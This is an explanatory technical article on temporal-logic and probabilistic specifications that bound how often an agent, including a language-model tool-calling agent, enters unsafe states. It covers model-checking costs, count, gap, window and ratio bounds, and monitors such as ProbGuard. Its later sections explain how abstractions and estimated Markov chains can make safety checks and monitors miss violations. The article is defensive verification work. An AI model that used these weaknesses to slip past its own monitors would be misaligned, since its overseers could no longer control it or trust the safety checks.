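# Bounding how often an agent enters unsafe states: temporal-logic specifications and what it costs to check them

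## Agent runs, branching time and model checking

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about how a system changes over time, such as "two trains never occupy the same track" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Model checking automatically decides whether a model of a system satisfies such a statement. Computer scientists developed both for circuits, communication protocols and programs that run side by side, but they apply to any agent whose behaviour we can describe as moves between states, such as a robot or a language model that calls software tools. The most obvious safety requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, but many useful agents cannot meet it. The alternative is to bound how often they enter one, for example at most k times, never twice within d steps, or in no more than 5% of steps. Each of these bounds must be defined exactly before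 it can be checked.

### States, runs and the tree of futures

Model checking starts with a graph called a *Kripke structure*, which *Counting CTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2012) defines as a finite set of states, a transition relation that lists which states can follow which, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so a run never ends. If the system can halt, the modeller adds a transition from the halting state to itself.

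The most important label here is u, which marks a state as unsafe. The label is an input to the logic, so no formula can determine who attaches it or how often they get it wrong.

Take a small agent with four states:

| State | What the agent does | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | plans | plan | s1, s2 |
| s1 | makes a safe tool call | none | s0 |
| s2 | makes an unsafe tool call | u | s3 |
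| s3 | undergoes a review | review | s0 |

After a safe call the agent returns directly to planning, but after an unsafe call it goes through a review first. The graph has two simple loops: s0 s1, which contains no unsafe state, and s0 s2 s3, in which one of the three states is unsafe.

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions, and a *prefix* is a finite initial part of a run. For instance, one of the four states in the prefix s0 s1 s0 s2 is unsafe. From s2, the agent must go through s3 and return to s0 before it has a choice again.

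Unrolling the graph from s0 gives an infinite tree. Its root is s0, with s1 and s2 as children. Below s1 is another copy of s0 with two children, and so on. Every infinite branch of the tree is a run. Linear-time logics represent the agent as a set of runs, each considered separately. Branching-time logics use the tree, which also records where runs diverge and which futures are still possible at each point.

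### LTL, CTL and CTL*

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977, builds formulas from labels, the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and") and operators that look along a run:

- X f holds at a position if f holds at the next position.
- F f holds if f holds now or at some later position.
- G f holds if f holds now and at every later position.
- f U g ("f until g") holds if g holds now or later, and f holds at every position before that.

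In LTL, "never unsafe" is written G ¬u, where u marks unsafe states. A model satisfies an LTL formula when all of its runs do, so LTL cannot express that some run has a given property.

Computation tree logic (CTL) adds the *path quantifiers* A, "on all runs from here", and E, "on some run from here". Each temporal operator must come directly after one of these, so the requirement is written AG ¬u in CTL. CTL and LTL can both express a plain "never" like this one, but LTL cannot express a claim about possibility such as AG EF plan, which means that the agent can get back to planning from every reachable state.

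CTL also has a gap that matters for rare unsafe behaviour. The LTL formula FG ¬u means that from some point on the run contains no more unsafe states. In *Model Checking*, Merz uses a three-state system to show why no simple CTL formula can replace it. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe state indefinitely or move to an unsafe state, from which it goes straight to a safe state that it never leaves. Every run satisfies FG ¬u because it contains at most one unsafe state. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG ¬u, is stricter because it requires every run to reach a state from which no unsafe state is reachable. It fails here because a run that stays in the first state forever can still move to the unsafe state at every point.

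CTL* contains both CTL and LTL, and it drops CTL's rule that quantifiers and temporal operators must alternate. The CTL* formula AFG ¬u ∧ AG EF plan combines a requirement that CTL cannot express with one that LTL cannot express. The four-state agent satisfies AG EF plan but violates AFG ¬u, because the run that repeats s0 s2 s3 keeps returning to s2, where u holds.

### The labelling algorithm

Before model checking, people proved concurrent programs correct by hand. In 1986, *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, replaced these proofs with a search of the program's state graph. The algorithm labels each state with the subformulas that are true there, starting with the smallest. When it reaches a larger subformula, it has already labelled each state with the parts that are true there, so it only has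 to evaluate the outermost operator.

For ¬ and ∧ the answer follows from the existing labels. EX f goes on every state with at least one successor that carries f, and AX f on every state whose successors all carry it. The two forms of "until" take more effort:

- For E[f U g], the algorithm labels all states that carry g. It then moves backwards along the transitions and adds each predecessor that carries f, until it finds nothing new.
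- For A[f U g], it searches forwards, depth first. A state that carries g succeeds at once, and a state with neither f nor g fails. A state with f alone succeeds only if all its successors do. If the search returns to a state that it is still examining, it has found a cycle on which g never arrives, and the formula fails there.

The other operators are abbreviations. EF f stands for E[true U f], AF f for A[true U f], AG f for ¬EF ¬f, and EG f for ¬AF ¬f.

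To check "never unsafe" on the example, the algorithm rewrites AG ¬u as ¬E[true U u] and proceeds as follows:

1. It puts *true* on all four states. The label u already stands on s2 alone.
2. It puts E[true U u] on s2, then on the predecessor s0, then on s1 and s3, which both lead to s0. Now all four states carry it.
3. It puts the negation on every state without E[true U u]. There is none.

AG ¬u therefore fails at s0, and in fact everywhere. The shortest counterexample is the prefix s0 s2.

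The forward search checks whether an unsafe state is inevitable, written AF u. State s0 is not labelled u, so the search moves on to s1. State s1 is not labelled u either, and its only successor is s0, which the search is still examining. The search has therefore found a loop between s0 and s1 that never reaches u, so AF u fails. The agent can avoid unsafe states forever by staying in this loop, but nothing in the graph forces it to.

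Each pass takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the whole check takes time proportional to that sum multiplied by the length of the formula. Here the graph has four states and five transitions and the formula has length four, so the check takes 36 units of work.

A counterexample is often more useful than the verdict. Merz describes the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a three-message exchange meant to let two parties prove their identities to each other. Researchers used model checking to find a flaw in it some 17 years after its publication. In Merz's own model, with two honest parties and an intruder able to remember a single message, the checker SPIN found the attack in a fraction of a second. After Merz repaired the second message, all the formulas held. This did not prove the protocol correct, because each honest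 party in the model could take part in only one exchange, so the check could not find attacks that mix several exchanges. Likewise, checking a model of an agent cannot reveal an unsafe action that the modeller left out.

### What a check costs

Researchers state the cost of a problem as a complexity class, which describes how the necessary time or memory grows with the length n of the input in the worst case. The classes that matter for bounds on unsafe states are these:

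- P: some algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, that is, in at most about n^c steps for a fixed c.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- Δ₂ᵖ: a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem if it may call an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
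- EXPTIME: time 2^p(n) is enough, for some polynomial p.
- 2EXPTIME: time 2^(2^p(n)) is enough, one exponential on top of another.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, but one may exist, since whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An NP-complete problem need not take exponential time either. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, that refute the old hypothesis that it needs exponential time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that these algorithms leave P versus NP unsettled.

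*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard complexity results side by side. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | P | EXPTIME |
| LTL | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| CTL* | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

A formula is satisfiable if at least one model satisfies it. AG ¬u is satisfiable because it holds in a model with a single safe state that transitions to itself, even though the four-state agent violates it. The model-checking column applies to checking an existing agent, and the satisfiability column applies to checking whether a specification contradicts itself.

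LTL model checking is usually easier than its PSPACE entry suggests. Sistla and Clarke proved that result in 1985, and Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, mapped how the complexity depends on the operators used. With F as the only temporal operator, deciding whether some run satisfies a formula is NP-complete. Checking G ¬u requires only a search for a reachable unsafe state. For LTL in general, *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the formula but linear in the model. The usual method, which Merz explains, translates the negated formula into an automaton with up to exponentially many locations, runs it in step with the model, and looks for a cycle that reveals a violating run.

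Formulas tend to be short and models large, so the size of the model normally limits what can be checked. An agent described by 20 yes-or-no variables can have 2^20 states, over a million, and each further variable doubles the number. Merz put the practical limit at the time at one to ten million reachable states. More processors may not help much with CTL. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) shows that CTL model checking is P-hard even with a single kind of CTL operator, and P-hardness is the usual evidence against large gains from parallel computing.

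Small additions to CTL can make model checking harder. CTL+ allows combinations such as E(F u ∧ F review) under one quantifier, and *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2001) proved that its model checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Schnoebelen's *Model checking branching-time temporal logics* describes a similar pattern for other logics between CTL and CTL*, where the algorithms make a limited number of calls to an NP oracle and the number depends on the logic.

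When a specification bounds the number of unsafe states, the complexity of checking it depends on how the bound is written. In binary, 1,000,000 takes 20 digits. In unary, where one stroke stands for each unit, it takes a million. Suppose a checker handles "at most k unsafe states" by copying the graph for every value of the count up to k. With k at one million, the four-state agent becomes a graph of about four million states. The graph's size is polynomial in the length of the input if k is written in unary and exponential if it is written in binary, although the computer does the same work either way. *Counting CTL* (Laroussinie and colleagues) assumes binary unless otherwise stated, and *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) also uses binary. A hardness result that depends on large binary constants matters little when k is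 small, such as 3.

### Where "never" is too strong

AG ¬u fails on the example even if A no longer covers absurd runs, such as the one on which the agent makes the unsafe call every time. Clarke and colleagues exclude such runs by letting the quantifiers range only over *fair* runs, which visit certain states infinitely often. This restriction doesn't change the complexity of the check. If fair runs must visit s1 infinitely often, the run that makes one unsafe call and only safe ones afterwards is still fair, and it still violates AG ¬u.

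A *Markov chain* is a graph of states in which every transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state. In a *Markov decision process*, a controller picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. If the controller follows a fixed rule for picking an action in each state, the process becomes a Markov chain.

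In the random version of the example, the agent moves from s0 to s2 with probability 0.1 and to s1 with probability 0.9; its other moves are certain. The chance of no unsafe call is 0.9^10, about 35%, in ten rounds of planning and about 0.5% in 50 rounds. Over an infinite run, the agent reaches s2 with probability 1.

A designer can delete the transition from s0 to s2 if the agent is still useful without it. Otherwise the requirement has to allow some unsafe states, and a verdict of "false" on AG ¬u doesn't show how many there are. Nayak and colleagues refine that verdict without putting any number into the formula. Their robust CTL gives each run one of five grades for "never unsafe": no unsafe states, finitely many unsafe states, infinitely many of both unsafe and safe states, only finitely many safe states, and no safe states. A formula that begins with A gets the worst grade of any run.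 The four-state agent gets the middle grade because its worst run repeats s0 s2 s3. An agent whose worst run contained one unsafe state in every million would get the same grade, so a specification has to count unsafe states to distinguish the two agents.

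## Choosing which bound is meant

"Unsafe states must be rare" can mean many things, and the four-state agent passes under some readings and fails under others. The simplest readings use no numbers, and ordinary temporal operators can express them.

### Bounds without numbers

There are three of these:

- G ¬u: the agent never enters an unsafe state.
- FG ¬u: the agent enters unsafe states only finitely often, so from some point on it stays safe.
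- GF ¬u: the agent is safe again and again, however often it is unsafe in between.

In *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) call G ¬u safety, FG ¬u persistence and GF ¬u recurrence. Each implies the next. The four-state agent satisfies only GF ¬u, which holds because every run keeps returning to the safe state s0.

FG ¬u is easy to mistranslate into CTL. AF AG ¬u is too strong, as Merz's three-state agent showed. AF EG ¬u is too weak, as Kim notes in *Temporal Logic*. It only requires every run to reach a state from which some run stays safe forever. The four-state agent satisfies AF EG ¬u immediately, since from s0 it could alternate between s0 and s1, yet it violates A FG ¬u.

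No other CTL formula works either. A FG ¬u belongs to CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern defined in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*. In *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL*, Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues (2026) give a general criterion that explains why CTL cannot express it. They add past operators to CTL and prove that this larger logic can express an LTL property exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. Such an automaton reads a run state by state, has one possible move at each step, and accepts the run if the automaton visits an accepting location infinitely often.

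Suppose one of these automata accepted exactly the runs with finitely many unsafe states. If it reads only safe states, it must eventually reach an accepting location, because it accepts the run that stays safe forever. If it then reads one unsafe state followed by only safe states, it must reach an accepting location again for the same reason. Repeating this step forever produces a run that the automaton accepts even though it has infinitely many unsafe states, which is a contradiction. So CTL cannot express FG ¬u, even with past operators. As of June 2026, after almost 40 years, it was still an open question whether an algorithm can decide if any given LTL formula has an equivalent CTL formula.

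A program can nevertheless check FG ¬u on a finite model in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. A FG ¬u holds exactly when no reachable unsafe state lies on a cycle. If one does, some run reaches it and goes round the cycle forever. Conversely, a run with infinitely many unsafe positions must visit some unsafe state twice, because there are only finitely many states, and the part of the run between the two visits is a cycle. The program therefore splits the reachable graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups of states that can all reach one another, and looks for an unsafe state in any component that contains a cycle. The four-state agent fails because it is a single component that includes the unsafe state s2.

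If no unsafe state lies on a cycle, no run visits the same unsafe state twice, so a model with five reachable unsafe states allows at most five visits to unsafe states on any run.

The cycle test doesn't work when the state includes real numbers, such as the position of a robot arm, because the system may never return to exactly the same state. Oumer and colleagues look instead for a function on the states that is never negative along a run, never rises from one state to the next, and drops by at least a fixed amount η at every unsafe state. If the function starts at V, the run contains at most V/η unsafe states. If the search finds no such function, a bound may still exist, because the search only covers functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials of a certain degree.

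### Robust CTL

Robust CTL (rCTL) turns these properties into a scale of five grades. Nayak and colleagues write each grade as four bits. For "always safe", the bits record whether G ¬u, FG ¬u, GF ¬u and F ¬u hold, in that order. The four-state agent's middle grade is 0011, because its worst run satisfies only GF ¬u and F ¬u. Requiring a grade of at least 0111 is the same as requiring A FG ¬u, so rCTL can express a property that CTL cannot.

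To find the states with at least that grade, the algorithm keeps a set T of approved states, which starts empty. In each round, it computes the largest set X in which every state either has all its successors in T, or is safe and has all its successors in X. It then replaces T with X, and repeats until T no longer changes.

Merz's agent, for example, has three states: a (safe, and the agent may stay there), b (unsafe) and c (safe, and the agent never leaves). Only c qualifies in the first round. In the second round, b qualifies because its only successor is c, and a qualifies because it is safe and its successors a and b are both in X. Under the usual computation for AF AG ¬u, a would never qualify, because all its successors would have to qualify first and a is one of them.

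Nayak and colleagues say that robustness comes "for free" because model checking is P-complete for both CTL and rCTL. However, their time bound for rCTL grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, while CTL's grows with the sum. For a million states and two million transitions, the product is almost 700,000 times the sum. The cycle test avoids this extra time when A FG ¬u is the whole specification.

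The grades are most useful for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, so does the agent". In CTL, such an implication is true whenever the environment misbehaves, whatever the agent does. In rCTL, it gets the top grade only if the agent's grade is at least as good as the environment's. In an example by Nayak and colleagues, the assumption is that office workers never enter a robot's dock, and the guarantee is that the robot can always return there in one step. The workers keep entering the dock but always leave, so the assumption gets grade 0011. The guarantee also gets 0011, so the implication gets the top grade, 1111.

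Five grades can't measure how rare unsafe states are, so *ω-Regular Robustness* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) defines a scale with infinitely many values. On this scale, the part of a run that repeats forever outweighs the part before it. A run with 100 unsafe states at the start and none afterwards therefore ranks above a run with one unsafe state in every 2,000 forever. But if the agent operates for only 10,000 steps, the higher-ranked run contains 100 unsafe states and the other contains five. A designer who cares about the total has to include a number in the specification.

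### Bounds with numbers

A *count bound* limits the total number of unsafe states on a run to k. The four-state agent violates it for every k, because it can repeat s0 s2 s3 any number of times. An unsafe situation that lasts for five states counts as five, even if the agent entered it only once. To count entries instead, the modeller needs a label for the first state of each unsafe stretch. The count can also restart. Laroussinie and colleagues describe a cash machine that must not pay out after three errors in the same session, so its count restarts with each session. The four-state agent makes at most one unsafe call between two reviews, so a count of its unsafe calls that restarts at each review never exceeds one.

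A *gap bound* requires at least d steps from one unsafe state to the next. After leaving s2, the agent must pass through s3 and s0 before it can return, which takes three steps. The bound therefore holds for d = 3 but not for d = 4.

A *window bound* allows at most k unsafe states among any n consecutive states. Engineers use such bounds, which they call weakly hard constraints, for control software that may occasionally miss a deadline. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia et al., 2021) also considers limits on consecutive misses and a minimum number of consecutive successes in each window. The four-state agent has at most one unsafe state in any three and at most four in any ten, since it can be unsafe at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 of a window. Any four consecutive states include at least two safe ones in a row. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal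 Logic* (2025) does this kind of counting with a single operator, which holds if a condition is true at a given number of steps within an interval.

A *prefix-ratio bound* requires the share of unsafe states so far to be at most p at every point of the run. On the prefix s0 s2 the share is already 1/2. Starting from s0, the agent can reach its second unsafe state at position 5 at the earliest and its third at position 8, so the share is at most 2/5 after the second and 3/8 after the third, and this maximum keeps falling towards 1/3. The tightest bound that holds from s0 is therefore 1/2. A single unsafe state makes up a larger share of a short prefix, so a bound of 5% forbids any unsafe state in the first 19 positions, which may not be what the designer meant.

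A *slack* c loosens the bound at the beginning, so that any stretch of n states may contain up to pn + c unsafe ones. The four-state agent satisfies this bound for p = 1/3 and c = 2/3. With p = 5% it fails for every c, because each pass through the loop s0 s2 s3 adds one unsafe state but raises the allowed number by only 0.15.

The *long-run frequency* is the limit of the share as the run goes on forever. For the four-state agent, it is 1/3 on the worst run and 0 on the best. On some runs the share never settles, so a cautious specification bounds its upper limit. For example, the agent could repeat the unsafe loop until that phase is ten times as long as everything before it, do the same with the safe loop, and keep alternating. The share would then swing between about 31% and 3% forever.

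A *conditional ratio* divides the number of unsafe states by the number of states in which a risk arose. If every tool call counts as a risk, those states are s1 and s2, and the ratio is 100% on the run that repeats s0 s2 s3. The agent can't lower this ratio by idling. If it added 17 safe idle states to each pass through the loop, its unsafe frequency would drop from 1/3 to 1/20, but all its tool calls would still be unsafe.

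### Probability and expectation

The bounds so far apply to every run, however improbable. For language-model agents, whose behaviour is random, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats safety as probabilistic and cites ProbGuard, a tool that bounds the probability of visiting an unsafe state.

A *probability bound* requires the agent to stay safe for a given number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, while an *expectation bound* limits the average number of unsafe states per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a probability bound but that the two are not equivalent. If the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, the probability of entering any is also at most δ, because every unsafe run includes at least one. The converse is false. An agent that has a 1% chance of entering 1,000 unsafe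 states and otherwise enters none stays safe with probability 99%, but its expected number of unsafe states is ten.

A bound on the average also allows individual runs to exceed it. In the random version of the four-state agent, which makes an unsafe call in 10% of rounds, the expected number of unsafe calls in ten rounds is one, but about 26% of runs have two or more.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit on a small decision process. Going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right does neither. If the damage may never exceed five, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right. If only the *expected* damage must stay within five, the optimal policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About a third of its runs exceed five units of damage, and about 2% exceed 20.

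Discounting complicates the choice further by giving later costs less weight. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes it even in a constraint that must hold with probability 1. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.99, the worst run of the four-state agent has a total discounted cost of about 33, although it contains infinitely many unsafe states. A limit on discounted cost therefore can't replace a count bound.

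### Which bounds imply which

One bound implies another if every run that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Vreman and colleagues call this domination. The table gives the main implications, each with a run that disproves the converse.

| This bound | implies | A run that satisfies only the implied bound |
|---|---|---|
| never | at most k | one unsafe state, then none |
| at most k | only finitely often | k + 1 unsafe states, then none |
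| only finitely often | long-run frequency 0 | an unsafe call in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| long-run frequency below 1 | safe again and again | safe only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| gap 3 | at most 4 in any 10 | four unsafe states in a row, then none |
| at most k in any n, with k < n | ratio k/n with some slack | k + 1 unsafe states in a row, then none |
| ratio p with slack | long-run frequency at most p | bursts of 1, 2, 3, … unsafe states, with j² safe states after the burst of length j |
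| prefix ratio p, with p < 1 | long-run frequency at most p | an unsafe first state, then none |
| conditional ratio q, with q < 1 | the same ratio over all states | s0 s2 s3 repeated, for a long-run ratio of 1/3 |

The last row assumes that every unsafe state counts as a risk.

A gap bound of d is the same as a window bound of at most one unsafe state in any d consecutive states. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) cites an exact test for whether one window bound implies another. In terms of unsafe states, "at most m in any b" implies "at most k in any q" exactly when k is at least the smaller of ⌈q/b⌉·m and ⌊q/b⌋·m + r, where r is the remainder of q divided by b. For m = 1, b = 3 and q = 10, both expressions equal 4, the figure for the four-state agent.

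The length of the window matters as well as the percentage. At most 1 in any 20 implies at most 5 in any 100, but the converse fails because the five may be consecutive. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which two consecutive missed deadlines violate "1 in 4" but satisfy "2 in 4".

Window bounds and prefix-ratio bounds don't imply each other. A window bound of at most 1 unsafe state in any 20 consecutive states allows the first state to be unsafe, but a 5% prefix ratio doesn't, because the unsafe share at that point is 100%. After a million safe states, the prefix ratio allows 52,631 unsafe states in a row, which the window bound forbids. A 5% ratio with slack 2 on every stretch, meaning at most 0.05n + 2 unsafe states in any n consecutive states, allows an unsafe first state but never more than two unsafe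 states in a row.

Some of these differences disappear when a bound must hold on *all* runs of a finite model. If every run has a long-run frequency of at most p, then at most a fraction p of the states in every reachable cycle are unsafe. Any stretch of n states in a run consists of cycles plus a leftover path that visits no state twice, so the number of unsafe states in it exceeds pn by at most the number of unsafe states in the model. A long-run frequency of at most p on every run therefore guarantees a ratio bound with slack. For p = 0, "frequency zero", "only finitely often" and "at most k, for some k" are therefore equivalent.

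The two bounds can differ in an infinite model. An agent might wait any number of steps, then make one unsafe call for each step it waited, and then stay safe forever. Every run has finitely many unsafe states, but no single k bounds the number for all runs. The agent needs infinitely many states to remember how long it waited.

### Matching the bound to the harm

The choice of bound depends mainly on what an unsafe state does:

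1. **If a single unsafe state causes irreversible harm**, such as deleting the only copy of a database, require G ¬u. If that is impossible, limit the probability of any unsafe state over the agent's whole time in service. A rate is the wrong kind of bound here, since 5% of 1,000 steps would permit 50 deletions.
2. **If the harm accumulates**, as with leaked records or lost money, limit the total. An expectation bound is enough if losses average out over many runs. If one bad run would be ruinous, the limit has to hold on every run, or with a probability close to 1.
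3. **If the system recovers but needs time**, use a gap bound at least as long as the recovery. A window bound is better if the system can absorb several unsafe states before it needs a rest.
4. **If the harm is tolerable at a certain rate**, as with small mistakes that users correct, use a ratio with slack, and decide whether to divide by all states or only by the risky ones. Long-run frequency alone is too weak for an agent with a short working life, because no finite beginning affects it.

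A specification can also combine bounds, for instance a ratio to limit the total and a window to prevent bursts.

The same agent can meet one bound and violate another, and the right bound depends on the harm an unsafe call does. If the review in s3 repairs all the damage from an unsafe call before the agent plans again, gap 3 is a reasonable requirement, and the four-state agent meets it. If each unsafe call leaks another customer's record, the requirement should be a count bound, which the agent violates however large k is.

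| Bound | Meaning | Verdict on the four-state agent, starting from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | no unsafe state, G ¬u | fails on the prefix s0 s2 |
| Only finitely often | no unsafe states from some point on, FG ¬u | fails, because s2 lies on a cycle |
| Safe again and again | infinitely many safe states, GF ¬u | holds |
| Count | at most k unsafe states on a run | fails for every k |
| Gap | at least d steps from one unsafe state to the next | holds up to d = 3 |
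| Window | at most k unsafe states in any n consecutive ones | holds for 1 in 3 and 4 in 10, fails for 1 in 4 |
| Prefix ratio | unsafe share at most p at every point | holds from p = 1/2 upwards |
| Ratio with slack | at most pn + c unsafe states in any n | holds for p = 1/3 and c = 2/3, fails for every p below 1/3 |
| Long-run frequency | limit of the unsafe share | 1/3 on the worst run |
| Conditional ratio | unsafe share of the tool calls | 100% on the worst run |
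| Probability | chance of no unsafe state in a given time | about 35% for ten rounds of the random version |
| Expectation | average number of unsafe states in a given time | 1 for ten rounds of the random version |

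## Getting a model and a formula for a language-model agent

A language-model agent doesn't come with a complete graph, as the four-state agent did. Its next action depends on its whole context, which includes the conversation so far, tool results, and often files and web pages. Nobody can list all the contexts that might arise, and the same context can lead to different actions. To check a bound, someone has to replace the agent with a smaller model. Whether the verdict applies to the agent depends on how the model's runs compare with the agent's.

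### Which verdicts carry over

A model *over-approximates* an agent if every run of the agent has a counterpart in the model with unsafe states at the same positions. If every run of the model satisfies a count, gap, window or ratio bound, then so does every run of the agent. The model may also have runs with no counterpart in the agent, and a violation that occurs only on those runs is a false alarm.

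A model *under-approximates* an agent if it contains only runs that the agent can produce, but perhaps not all of them. Any violation in such a model is therefore one that the agent can commit. If the model contains no violation, the agent may still violate the bound on a run that the model lacks.

The path quantifier E reverses this. If a run in an under-approximation returns to planning, then the agent can return to planning, because every run in the under-approximation is real. In an over-approximation, that run may be one the agent cannot produce. The formula AG EF plan uses both quantifiers, so in general neither kind of model is enough to decide whether it holds.

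### Workflow graphs and permissions

Many agents run inside a framework that fixes part of their behaviour in code, as a graph of model calls, tools and human approvals. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The user writes policies in a small language with seven forms of rule. The tool turns each policy into a finite automaton, runs it in step with the graph, and looks for a path that breaks the policy. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and colleagues' systematic review of 38 studies, 27% of the 18 workflows in Agentproof's benchmark had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. The benchmark's purpose was to test the tool, so these percentages don't show how common such defects are in practice.

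A workflow graph over-approximates the agent if it includes every transition the code permits, even those the language model would never choose. An instruction in the prompt doesn't remove a transition from the graph. Suppose the four-state agent goes to review after an unsafe call only because of an instruction in its prompt. The graph then needs a transition from s2 straight back to s0 as well, which reduces the guaranteed gap between unsafe states from three steps to two. If the framework starts the review, the graph doesn't need the extra transition and the gap stays at three steps.

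What a formula guarantees also depends on how much each node covers. A workflow graph may show a whole sub-agent as one node, even if it makes 20 tool calls per run. "At most one unsafe node in any three" would then allow 20 unsafe calls in a row. A tool that can run arbitrary shell commands causes a similar problem, because its single node can stand for almost any action.

According to the review, such checks need a finite graph written in advance, whereas most deployed agents make up their plans as they go. A permission graph still covers these agents, because it has a transition from each state for every tool the agent may call there and so contains every plan the agent could devise. But checking it proves little. If the agent may call an unsafe tool at any time, some run of the graph calls one at every step. Only a limit enforced by the code can rule that run out.

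Another option is to model the environment by hand and query the language model for its actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, and the language model picks each action from a prompt that describes only the current state. If identical prompts always produce identical outputs, the model's choices turn the decision process into a Markov chain that a standard tool can check. The agent's choices are exact, so any error comes from the description of the environment. But the method excludes agents that remember earlier steps, and the open models in the experiments performed worse than conventional reinforcement-learning agents.

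Language models can also write the formal model. The review describes a study in which GPT-5 translated plans into Kripke structures and LTL formulas, and classified whether the plans met their specifications with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.3%. However, nobody verified that the generated structures matched the plans. If a structure omits some real transitions and includes invented ones, it is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, so any verdict on it may not hold for the plan.

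### How merging two states can destroy a gap bound

When a graph is too large, *predicate abstraction* describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts and merges the states that agree on all of them. To over-approximate the original graph, the merged graph must have a transition from one group to another whenever any state in the first group has a transition to any state in the second.

Suppose we describe each state of the four-state agent by whether it is unsafe and whether the agent is making a tool call. Neither planning (s0) nor review (s3) is unsafe or involves a tool call, so they merge into one state, m. The transition from s3 to s0 becomes a loop from m to itself. The transitions from s2 to s3 and from s1 to s0 now lead to m. From m, the agent can also go to s1 or s2.

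The merged graph allows the run that repeats m s2, with an unsafe state at every second step. The real agent can't follow this run, because after s2 it reaches s3 and must then go to s0 before making another call.

| Tightest bound that holds on all runs | Original graph | After merging s0 and s3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| Window with one unsafe state | 1 in any 3 | 1 in any 2 |
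| Prefix ratio, starting from planning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Long-run frequency | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A checker would therefore report that gap 3 fails. We can check whether this is a false alarm by replaying the offending run on the original agent. The run gets stuck at s3, so the alarm is false. We can fix this by adding a fact that separates the two states, such as whether a review is under way.

Merging s1 and s3 instead also leaves three states, but it does not change any verdict about u. Both s1 and s3 are safe and lead only to s0, so the merged graph produces the same patterns of safe and unsafe states as the original.

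Merging a safe state with an unsafe one is more dangerous. If s2 and s3 become one state labeled u, the model falsely shows that the agent can stay unsafe forever. If the merged state isn't labeled u, the model contains no unsafe states, and a checker will report that AG ¬u holds for an agent that violates it. States that differ on u should therefore never be merged.

### Markov chains estimated from recorded runs

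We can record the agent and count the transitions it makes instead of writing down all possible ones. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a system earlier called Pro2Guard, does this for household agents and self-driving cars. In the household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state describes whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The probability of a transition is its share of all recorded departures from the state where it starts. The agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 departures from the state "stove off, agent in kitchen", so this transition gets a probability of about 17%.

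The specification is AG ¬unsafe. ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current state onwards, using probabilistic CTL (PCTL), a logic that replaces CTL's A and E with statements such as "with probability at least 0.9". If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The transition probabilities in an estimated chain can be too low or too high. If they were computed from the raw counts, a transition that never occurred in the recordings would get probability zero. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every transition that domain experts consider possible. Suppose the agent left a state 30 times, and the state has three possible successors, one of them unsafe and never visited. The estimated probability of moving to the unsafe successor is then 1/33, about 3%, even if the true probability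 is one in a million.

Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs for each household task and each driving scenario. An event that occurs in 9.5% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. They calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving they give 185 to 1,016 runs, but for a weaker guarantee. Even an error of 10 percentage points is large when the bound is 5%, because an estimated 97% chance of staying safe would be compatible with a true chance of 87%.

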